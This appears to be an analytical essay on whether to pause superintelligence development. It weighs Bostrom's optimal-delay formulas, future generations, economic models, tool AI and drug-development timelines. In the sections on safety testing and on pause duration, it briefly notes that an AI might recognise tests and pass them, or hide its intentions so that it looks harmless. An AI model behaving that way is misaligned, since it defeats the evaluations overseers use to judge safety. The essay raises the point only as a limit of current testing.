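Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A player risks death and gains nothing by surviving, so it is better not to play. Bostrom objects that this leaves out what happens to people who don't play. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within some decades unless medicine changes drastically. In his surgery comparison, a patient with severe heart disease can expect to live for several more months without an operation, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill him at once, but if it works he gains many years of better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying before one turns up.

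The comparison helps show why timing matters, but it exaggerates the urgency. The heart patient has months left, while the average living person has about forty years. Someone with forty years left whose surgeon was improving quickly would probably delay the operation for a while. Humanity as a whole also isn't dying, since people have children before they die.

About 62 million people die each year, so a 14-day delay would allow up to 2.4 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, and a six-month pause up to 31 million. These are upper limits because they assume that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, and that each day's delay in AI would postpone the cures by a full day. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the number of people who now die in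 fifteen months. By this crude count, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He treats the launch as a single event to keep the mathematics simple. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would develop treatments that hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, life expectancy would be roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years from launching and 40 years from not launching. Launching therefore gives a higher life expectancy if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

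Bostrom's 97% result shows only when life expectancy would rise, and he doesn't conclude that a risk that high would be acceptable. The calculation leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, and it gives a person's thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. He also writes that none of his models supports a particular policy by itself.

One reader restated the result to show how little we can conclude from life expectancy. It would rise by the same amount if a launch were certain to kill a random 97% of people and gave the other 3% their 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that a massacre, yet in one respect it is better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology go ahead, even when the expected numbers are the same.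 That is a fair answer to the charge that he would accept the massacre, but it relies on a moral difference that the calculation leaves out, which confirms that we can't settle the matter with the calculation.

The choice between developing advanced AI now and never developing it is of little use for judging a pause, because anyone who supports a temporary pause wants neither option.

### A formula for the best delay

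Bostrom's second model lets people choose the date. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some people die who would otherwise have reached the launch. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best delay in years.
- p0 is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
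- m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 to match 40 years of remaining life.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk. It equals −ln(1 − g), where g is the share of the remaining risk that a year's work removes.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait at all.

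Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243 = 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%. Life expectancy, counting the years of waiting, is about 910 years, compared with 700 years for an immediate launch.

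In the first year of waiting, safety work lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is only about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Each later year removes less risk, because less is left, and causes a larger loss, because the people who die would have had a better chance of surviving the launch. After 9.4 years, the gain and the loss from waiting longer are equal.

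If safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, the first year of waiting gains half a percentage point and loses more than one, so the best delay is zero. If it removes 50% a year, the best delay is about 3.9 years, because by then the risk has fallen to about 3% and more waiting would gain little. The best delay is therefore longest when safety work is neither very fast nor very slow. The table gives the best delays Bostrom reports for several starting risks. The last column, derived from his formula, gives the level to which the risk must fall before launching is best.

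| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

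The formula also gives a maximum worthwhile delay for any starting risk below 97%. If the starting risk is 20%, waiting more than about 3.3 years isn't worthwhile at any rate of safety progress. The maximum is about 9.6 years at 50% and about 26 years at 90%. So a person who accepted all of Bostrom's premises could reject a fifty-year ban without knowing how fast safety research progresses.

Some of the results are very hard to accept. If the starting risk is 95% and safety never improves, launching at once comes out best, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 70 years, compared with 40 for ordinary life. Hardly anyone who believed the risk was 95% would agree. Most people must therefore care about something other than their expected years of life.

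### Impatience, caution and a late pause

Bostrom adds several complications, including a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which someone counts later benefits for less. At 3% a year, the prospect of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of life today, and the prospect of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching from 97% to about 44%. In the worked example, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the possible gain is smaller while an early death matters nearly as much as before.

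He then supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. People would lose more by waiting, so the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

Risk aversion lengthens the best delay again. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by making a lifespan's value proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, which isn't enough to justify an even chance of death. With all of these adjustments, the best delay is 8.4 years, and launching then would still carry about a 21% risk of extinction. The 0.74 figure may still understate risk aversion. Without discounting, it implies that a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between dying today and living 103 more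 years, which many people would surely refuse. The studies behind the figure concerned lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how people would bet on a life of a thousand years.

Bostrom says that these checks move the results in predictable directions without overturning them. That holds when safety work removes at least a tenth of the risk each year. When it removes only 1% a year, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% rises from nothing to 29 years when the discount rate is added, falls back to nothing when later life is also assumed to be twice as good, and then rises to 4.4 years when risk aversion is added. Anyone who thinks alignment research is slow therefore has little reason to trust a single figure from these models.

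Of his models, the phase model most affects his practical advice. The earlier models assume a constant rate of safety progress. In the phase model, researchers progress at a moderate rate while they have only weaker systems to study, and much faster once they can directly test a system capable of becoming superintelligence. In his scenarios, safety work on such a system removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. The first two periods remove almost half of the risk in 1.3 years. At the 5% rate, the next five years reduce it only from 52% of its original level to 40%.

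It is therefore often best to pause for a few months or a little over a year once the system exists. If the system exists today and the later rate is 5%, Bostrom's optimal pause is zero for a starting risk of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. A starting risk of 50% would still be about 26% when the pause ended.

Bostrom also considers speeding up the phase before the system is built, and finds that people often should. Suppose the system would normally take five more years to build, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk a year. The best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come four years sooner than if people waited five years and paused for 3.6 months, but with a risk of about 10.5% instead of 8.2%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor,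 slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to slow down just before using it fully.

This advice is consistent with Amodei's view that a slowdown is worth more now than in 2023, and with the older idea that developers should do most of their safety work late. But the rates of 70% and 25% are unmeasured assumptions. A short late pause also requires someone who can stop at the right moment and start again, and Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. A close race might bring companies to the dangerous system sooner but leave them no time for the pause that was supposed to make it safe.

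### Different death rates and smaller gains

The death rate of 1/40 in Bostrom's formula matches the 40 years the average person has left, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year. That is 200 million deaths, about three times the real number. People face a low risk of death when young and a high one when old, so fewer would die during the first years of a pause than his model implies.

Carlsmith uses an annual death rate of 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths among eight billion people. Neither he nor Bostrom reports the result of putting this rate into Bostrom's formula. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about 11 years instead of 8 months, so the simple model no longer gives much reason to hurry.

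Twenty years is probably a bit too long, because today's population would age during the pause and its death rate would rise. If the rate had reached 1% a year by launch, the best delay would be about 17 years. The correction still nearly doubles the answer without changing any assumptions about AI or morality.

Critics can also question the 1,400 years, since ageing may be much harder to stop than Bostrom supposes, even for a superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligence raises the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60. The highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never is then one in three. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress again, the timing formula gives a best delay of about 20 years.

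Being unsure about life extension makes much less difference. If a safe superintelligence were equally likely to give people 1,400 years or to add nothing, they could expect 720 years on average, still far more than the 40 they would have without it. The best delay would increase only from 9.4 years to 9.6. To reject Bostrom's result on these grounds, a critic has to be nearly certain that the gains will be modest.

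Outcomes worse than death would matter more. The worst result in Bostrom's models is that everyone dies at launch. If a failed launch might instead leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, some would consider that worse than extinction and accept less risk. However, Bostrom also mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. His limits apply to the risk of extinction, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher.

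### Adding future generations

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. He finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people to care about the far future. Bostrom has left the impersonal analysis for later, and Häggström answers that if superintelligence is built too soon, there might be no chance to do it. He also doubts that the models describe what living people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand years of life, and wouldn't answer 20% or even 1%.

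Bostrom does consider concern for other people, but only for those already alive. An old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may prefer an earlier one for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. The models contain nothing that would cancel out a wish for there to be people in 2200. One reader asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way. They were also going to die, so each generation would have had grounds to risk the existence of everyone who came later for a slim chance of escaping death. This is a strong objection. It shows that a policy based only on the interests of the living could easily have prevented today's people from existing, though it doesn't show that those interests are unimportant.

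Bostrom himself once argued the opposite, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), that someone who counts all possible lives equally should care much more about safety than about speed. He argued that the universe holds enough energy for a vast number of future lives, and that every year in which nobody uses it is a huge loss. But the energy will last for billions of years, and extinction would forfeit all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a 1% chance of losing that future is as bad as a delay of ten million years. Häggström distrusts this sort of calculation too. In 2016 he wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking one of Bostrom's claims about future lives literally, and he now says the same of the new paper.

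Even on the impersonal view, humanity can't wait for ten million years, because something else might destroy it first. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people here would be a serious moral omission. He treats civilisation as if it were a single person with a yearly risk of death. He puts the existential risk from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Earlier work by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, has the same structure.

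Carlsmith gives no single best date, but Bostrom's formula can supply one. Suppose m0 is 0.1% and a safe superintelligence would remove all the other risks, so that m1 is zero. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for civilisation's survival is about 38 years, which leaves a risk of just under 1% at launch. If safety work removes only 1% a year, a person who cares only about civilisation's survival should wait about 170 years, whereas one who counts only the living should launch at once. Even with a starting risk of 2%, the top of Belrose's range, the best delay for survival is about seven years at 10% progress a year.

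These figures depend heavily on the 0.1% yearly risk. If other technologies raised it to 1%, the 38 years would shrink to about 17. Carlsmith considers this his biggest doubt about a long delay, since AI may itself make biological weapons easier to build during the delay. But he also points out that the years after a safe superintelligence arrives might be dangerous in other ways. In that case m1 wouldn't be zero, and a longer delay would be worthwhile.

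Few people hold either view in its pure form. Suppose people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the original example, with Bostrom's death rate, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Life expectancy changes slowly with the length of the delay when it is near its peak, so even a modest concern for the future would justify waiting long enough to make the launch much safer.

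### What growth models add

Economists have considered income as well as lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines a society that can use AI to grow its economy faster but faces a constant yearly risk of extinction while it does so. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the society should run the AI depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people.

In a simple model, how long people should run a risky AI depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses value to them. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people at first value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years. Their consumption would grow about 55-fold, and they would face a 33% chance of extinction over that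 time. If extra income loses value faster, so that an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when income doubles, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. In both cases they should eventually stop because, as they get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and would lose more by dying.

This seems to favour caution in rich countries, but Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths. People who may not care much about a tenth car still care about another decade of life. So the economic argument for haste, like Bostrom's, depends mainly on medicine, and it is much weaker for someone who expects AI to bring wealth but few cures.

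In Jones's basic model, waiting doesn't make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include safety progress. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model gives a reason for speed that doesn't depend on medical advances from AI. According to Bostrom, Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is now in a period when it is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might shorten that period and improve the odds of survival, even if it raised the risk for a while. This would hardly reassure someone who thinks superintelligence is the doomsday technology, since AI-driven growth would bring the danger at the same time as the wealth.

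In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology while it is still learning about the dangers. They find that adoption should normally be gradual and speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a more promising technology should spread more slowly at first, because a disaster would do more harm. This reasoning applies better to the use of AI across an economy, where one industry can adopt a system before the rest, than to a superintelligence that might escape control in its first laboratory, so it supports slow deployment more directly than a halt to training.

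### Nobody knows how fast safety improves

The most important number in these calculations is the rate at which research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured it. Researchers can count the attacks that a model resists or the errors that a test catches, but they have no way to convert these counts into a probability of extinction. They also disagree about the starting risk, which Belrose puts at 1 to 2% and MIRI at 90%.

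Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work removes more than the share of the risk shown in the next table. The table covers several levels of risk and uses Bostrom's formula with his death rate, with Carlsmith's death rate, and with Carlsmith's figure for the other dangers that civilisation faces.

| Present risk from launching | Living people, 2.5% die each year | Living people, 0.75% die each year | Civilisation, 0.1% other risk each year |
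|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

To justify a one-year delay, a person who puts the risk at 20% and uses the more realistic death rate needs to believe only that a year's work would remove about a fortieth of the risk. Thousands of researchers with advanced models to study could plausibly do that. If the same person put the risk at 1%, the work would have to remove half of it, which is far less plausible. So people who disagree about a short delay often disagree mainly about how large the risk is now, even if they argue about the value of research.

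Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that further delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points a year, for someone who cares mostly about civilisation's survival, and 1 percentage point a year, for someone who cares mostly about people alive now. He expects that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years. He thinks researchers could easily lower the risk this fast for some years, though perhaps not for decades, but this is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet. It is easy to believe if the risk starts at 20% or more, but a risk that starts at 2% could fall by a full percentage point a year for two years at most.

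The rate of progress also depends on the kind of delay. If Belrose is right that researchers learn little from weak models, a ban that kept them from studying strong ones would lose as many lives as any other delay of the same length but improve safety much less. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost no progress from today's researchers, so on their view the risk would stay nearly level for a long time and fall only after more intelligent people took over the work. A formula that assumes steady progress from the first year doesn't fit that plan, though it does show how large the losses from the early years would be if only people alive today were counted.

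A delay can be useful even when it doesn't make a system safer, because tests may reveal how safe it already is. Bostrom models this with a system whose true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. Before any test, the average risk is 50%. Ignoring any improvement in the meantime, one pass lowers the estimate to about 20% and a second to about 12%, while a failure at the first test would raise it to about 80%. In such a case, people should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. But a system able to recognise a test could pass every time, which would make a pass poor evidence of safety. Bostrom's model leaves out this possibility, so his results probably make an early launch look better than it would be with current tests.

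Uncertainty about progress also affects what the conditions for ending a pause should be. Carlsmith warns advocates against very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety or an extremely broad consensus, because waiting has its own dangers however safe the AI has become. Suppose the risk has fallen to 1% and research still removes a tenth of it each year. Another year would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the existential risk from everything else in that year. A rule requiring near certainty would prolong the pause past that point, harming people who are ill and civilisation as a whole. The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for broad scientific consensus, could have this effect if scientists were slow to agree.

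If safety research stalled, a rule based on the rate of progress would favour launching at once in all three columns of the table, even with the risk still at 30%, because further waiting would gain nothing. Most people would rather look for another line of research, or wait in case someone found one. That can be reasonable, since a stall may end, but the longer they waited, the more they would be relying on a discovery that might never come.

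## What would stop and what would continue

The estimates of lives lost to delay assume that every month without better AI is also a month without better medicine. Advocates of a pause dispute this, because they want to stop only frontier AI and expect specialised AI, the use of existing models and the rest of science to continue. Elmore and De Simone accept that companies would release no new frontier models during a pause, but they expect the pause to be "filled with research, learning, social reflection and innovation". How well this answers the freeze charge depends on how much good existing AI can still do, and on how much new science requires models not yet built.

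### Building tools instead

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot that only answers questions may be general and very capable but does nothing by itself. Aguirre calls such systems tool AI and wants companies to build plenty of them instead of superintelligence. He would forbid systems that have all three properties at the level of the best humans, at least until scientists know how to control them.

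Governments would enforce this partly by limiting computation. No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total, about fifty times what GPT-4 needed, or run faster than 10^20 operations a second, a speed that would require at least 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre would also make companies pay for any harm caused by a system that combined all three properties, even if nobody had been careless, and their executives might face criminal charges. If a company could show that its system was weak, narrow or passive, only the ordinary liability rules would apply. This would give companies a financial reason to prefer tools.

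Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" this way, because biologists with better tools could do much of what a superintelligence might do for them. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web version of his chapter on tools, quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of about GPT-4's size were enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Webb was giving an opinion rather than a calculated estimate. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

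Carlsmith agrees that the range of harmless systems may be large, but he suspects that the trade-offs will be harsher than Aguirre hopes, and he warns advocates not to play them down. Aguirre supports this suspicion in his own notes, where he writes that improving any of the three properties a lot tends to improve the others, and that it is hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could make autonomous. A programmer can make a chatbot autonomous by writing software that carries out its suggestions and reports back the results. Customers also want AI that finishes whole jobs, and companies now sell it, so Aguirre's line may already be close to products people use.

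His plan applies an older idea. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom assumes that if research continues, people will eventually develop most possible technologies. Blocking a dangerous one forever may therefore be hopeless, but the order in which technologies arrive can still matter a great deal. If somebody learns to engineer a deadly virus, a society that can already make vaccines in weeks is much safer than one that can't.

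In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed d/acc, short for defensive acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, and he prefers those that work without a central authority. It's hard to call this a freeze, since most of the plan is about building things. But the defences might not be ready in time. In January 2025 Buterin wrote that if milder measures such as liability rules weren't enough, he would support an emergency mechanism to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. A cut that large would stop much more than the training of new models, because existing models run on the same kinds of chips.

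Carlsmith points out that good tools would also reduce the harm of waiting. If weaker AI helped doctors save more patients during a slowdown, or helped governments prevent pandemics, fewer people would die because of each year of delay.

### What existing AI has yet to deliver

American firms use only a small part of what existing models can do. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) cite Census Bureau surveys in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers but used AI for few tasks. They therefore assume that people use AI in only a tenth of the cases where it could help. From records of Claude's use, they estimate that AI could help with about 14% of all work, which would mean people now use it for about 1.4%.

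Their most cautious scenario is close to a pause. The time people save on each task stays at its present level, while AI use spreads to 4% of all work by 2030. GDP is then 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. Part of this gain comes from AI that can do new kinds of work, which a strict pause would prevent. Without that part, the gain would be about 1.1%, because in the model it is roughly proportional to the share of work done with AI. If firms used existing AI wherever it could help, the gain would be 5 to 6%.

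Anthropic had earlier published a much higher estimate. *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025) took 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The tasks averaged 1.4 hours, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. If the whole American economy adopted models of that level over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster. The method leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting answers. Randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14 to 56%, and some have found that AI slowed people down.

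Anthropic then allowed for tasks that Claude fails at, which lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 once the researchers also assumed that the slowest tasks hold up the rest. Over ten years that adds up to 6 to 8% instead of almost 20%. But Anthropic (2026) took its data from November 2025, so a pause now would leave people with better models than the ones it measured. People may also get more out of the same model with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often, though people who keep using Claude may be those who were good at it from the start.

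In software, where AI has spread fastest, much of the extra work hasn't reached customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026). An advocate of a pause can argue that firms have yet to turn existing AI into useful products, but a critic can reply that the missing benefits may never appear, or may appear only when AI can also do the testing, design and selling.

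Charles Jones, who co-wrote the working paper, attributes gaps of this kind to weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, he notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Large gains therefore arrive only when AI can do nearly all the steps of a job. Harm can come sooner, because breaking one link can be enough. A model that was superhuman only at programming could help somebody hack a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws on Jones's paper to suggest that the effect on growth may look modest for a couple of decades, although AI might help medical researchers sooner. If the benefits come slowly and the dangers quickly, a short pause would sacrifice little and might prevent a lot of harm.

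Other forecasters expect far more. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites predictions that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. At the top of that range, a one-year delay would lose several times what existing models might add in ten years. Much depends on whether AI speeds up innovation, because that gain compounds. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes a forecast in which productivity grows by 33% over twenty years without AI. If AI makes workers more productive and also adds a percentage point a year through faster innovation, output nearly doubles. A pause would let firms collect the one-off gain from existing models but might postpone much of the compounding gain from faster innovation.

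### How much new science needs frontier models

The strongest evidence that frontier models can do new science comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because nobody has to run an experiment and a computer can check the answer. A pause on training wouldn't take this model away, since it already exists, but a rule about releasing models, such as the Sanders–Casar bill's rule on federal approval, might keep mathematicians from using it.

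Evidence from the laboratory sciences is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The *New York Times* reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because a model might find something useful in data that people had spent years collecting. If so, the discovery depended on both the model and the laboratory work, and a frontier pause would not affect the laboratory work.

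Specialised systems have a longer record in biology. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 contest, organisers gave competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that AlphaFold's median error was about one ångström, less than the width of a typical atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. That is about 2 × 10^20 operations, or one five-thousandth of the cap in the Scher treaty.

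Some newer biological systems are much larger. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, just over the treaty's cap. Thomas Hayes and colleagues reported in 2025 that it had produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. So the claim that specialised AI would continue is true under Aguirre's cap but only partly true under the treaty's. Specialised systems also use methods from general AI research. ESM3 is built much like a language model, and AlphaFold relies on a technique first developed for translating text. A long halt to general AI research would therefore eventually affect biology, even if no rule mentioned it.

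Korinek and colleagues expect faster research to add well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because scientists still have to do the physical work. They think the true effect is probably larger, since the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The model also stops in 2030, before robots might do much of that physical work.

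### One drug from target to approval

Suppose a company already suspects that blocking a certain protein would help treat a disease that scars the lungs. The table shows how long each remaining step usually takes. The first two times are 2010 estimates by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The others come from a survey covering 2011–2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group.

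| Step | Typical time | What a frontier pause might slow | What would set the pace anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule that blocks the protein | 4.5 years | Suggesting molecules and planning experiments | Chemists who make and test the molecules |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | Some analysis of results | The time that harmful effects take to appear |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 2.3 years | Paperwork | Recruiting and watching volunteers |
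| Phase 2 trial, the first real test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | Choosing suitable patients | The course of the disease |
| Phase 3 trial in many more patients | 3.3 years | Paperwork | Recruiting patients and following them for months or years |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | Drafting the application | Officials who examine the evidence |

A pause would barely delay a drug already in trials. It would delay a project that was just starting by more, but usually by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a new frontier model would let chemists do the first step twice as fast, but a one-year pause kept them from using it. In that year they would do what they could otherwise have done in six months, so the drug would arrive six months late. Even if the model made them ten times as fast, the delay would be about eleven months. The assumption that a year's delay in AI postpones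 every cure by a year is therefore too pessimistic for ordinary drugs. It fits better if only superintelligence could find the cure.

Specialised AI can already shorten the first step in developing a drug. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, chose a protein involved in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal lung disease, and had a candidate molecule about 18 months later. Testing it in patients has been slower. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial was too small and too short to show that the drug saves lives, so larger and longer trials were still needed.

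Critics of a pause have a stronger argument when they say AI could reduce drug failures than when they say it could speed up drug development. In the trade group's survey, only 7.9% of drugs that entered trials won approval, and phase 2 had the lowest pass rate, about 29%. If better AI improved the choice of targets enough to double the phase 2 rate, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates, even if every trial took as long as before. Postponing that would harm many patients. This benefit is still largely unproven, because a new way of choosing targets has to go through years of trials before anyone knows whether it works.

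Trials can also get faster without better AI. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year from published genetic sequence to emergency authorisation, because companies ran several steps at once and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Governments that paused frontier AI could do the same for other urgent diseases, which would be a practical answer to the charge that they were leaving patients to wait.

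### What each kind of halt would stop

A ban on superintelligence alone would stop the least. Companies could go on improving their models below the limit, and every step in the drug example would continue. People would lose the chance of the very long lives in Bostrom's calculations. Because nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, careful regulators would set the limit some way below that point and stop some ordinary improvements too.

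The effect of a cap on training depends mostly on how high it is. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times as high as the Scher treaty's. His would allow biological models much larger than ESM3, while the treaty would prevent anyone from training another ESM3 unless officials made an exception. A cap may also have to fall over time as training becomes more efficient. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If all AI improved at that rate, and regulators kept lowering his cap to hold capability steady, it would reach the treaty's level in about seven and a half years (2.5^7.5 is roughly 1,000). By then, rules written for a handful of companies would apply to many universities and hospitals. Limits on the supply of chips would affect even more groups, including robot makers, who train their machines partly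 in simulations.

A halt to all AI research would come closest to the freeze that critics describe. Researchers would have to stop improving systems that read medical scans, predict the shapes of proteins or design drugs, and would have to stop most work on alignment. None of the main proposals goes that far. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose on research into more efficient methods comes nearest, because the same methods often improve both chatbots and protein models. Even under a complete halt, doctors could finish the trials they had begun, firms could keep learning to use the models they had, and chemists could look for new drugs in the ways that produced nearly all of today's medicines.

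## Whether a temporary pause would end

The harm from any of these halts would depend on how long it lasted. Doctors and chemists could get by with existing AI for a year or two, but after thirty years they would have missed many improvements. Critics who could accept a short pause therefore often object that it wouldn't stay short. This objection applies to conditional bans and to proposals that their sponsors describe as temporary, such as the 2023 letter and the Sanders–Casar pause, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares's ban, which is openly indefinite.

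### Why governments might keep extending a pause

Barnett made a detailed case for this objection in 2023. He estimated a 10 to 50% chance that the law would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. By advanced AI he meant systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work cheaply. Legislators might ban such systems outright, or impose a temporary halt and keep extending it. They might also keep AI legal but let regulators impose so many requirements that nobody could build it. Nuclear power stations are still legal to build in the United States, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. Barnett blames this partly on agencies that could keep adding requirements with no obvious limit.

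Barnett expects a pause to continue by default because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. The system people fear most, one that hides its intentions, would look harmless even under close examination. If the law demanded proof, developers wouldn't have it after six months, and Barnett doubts they would have it after decades. The ban would also attract supporters with other motives, such as workers who fear for their jobs, and the people who had asked for a short pause would no longer control it. Chips and methods would accumulate in the meantime, so lifting the ban would look more dangerous every year.

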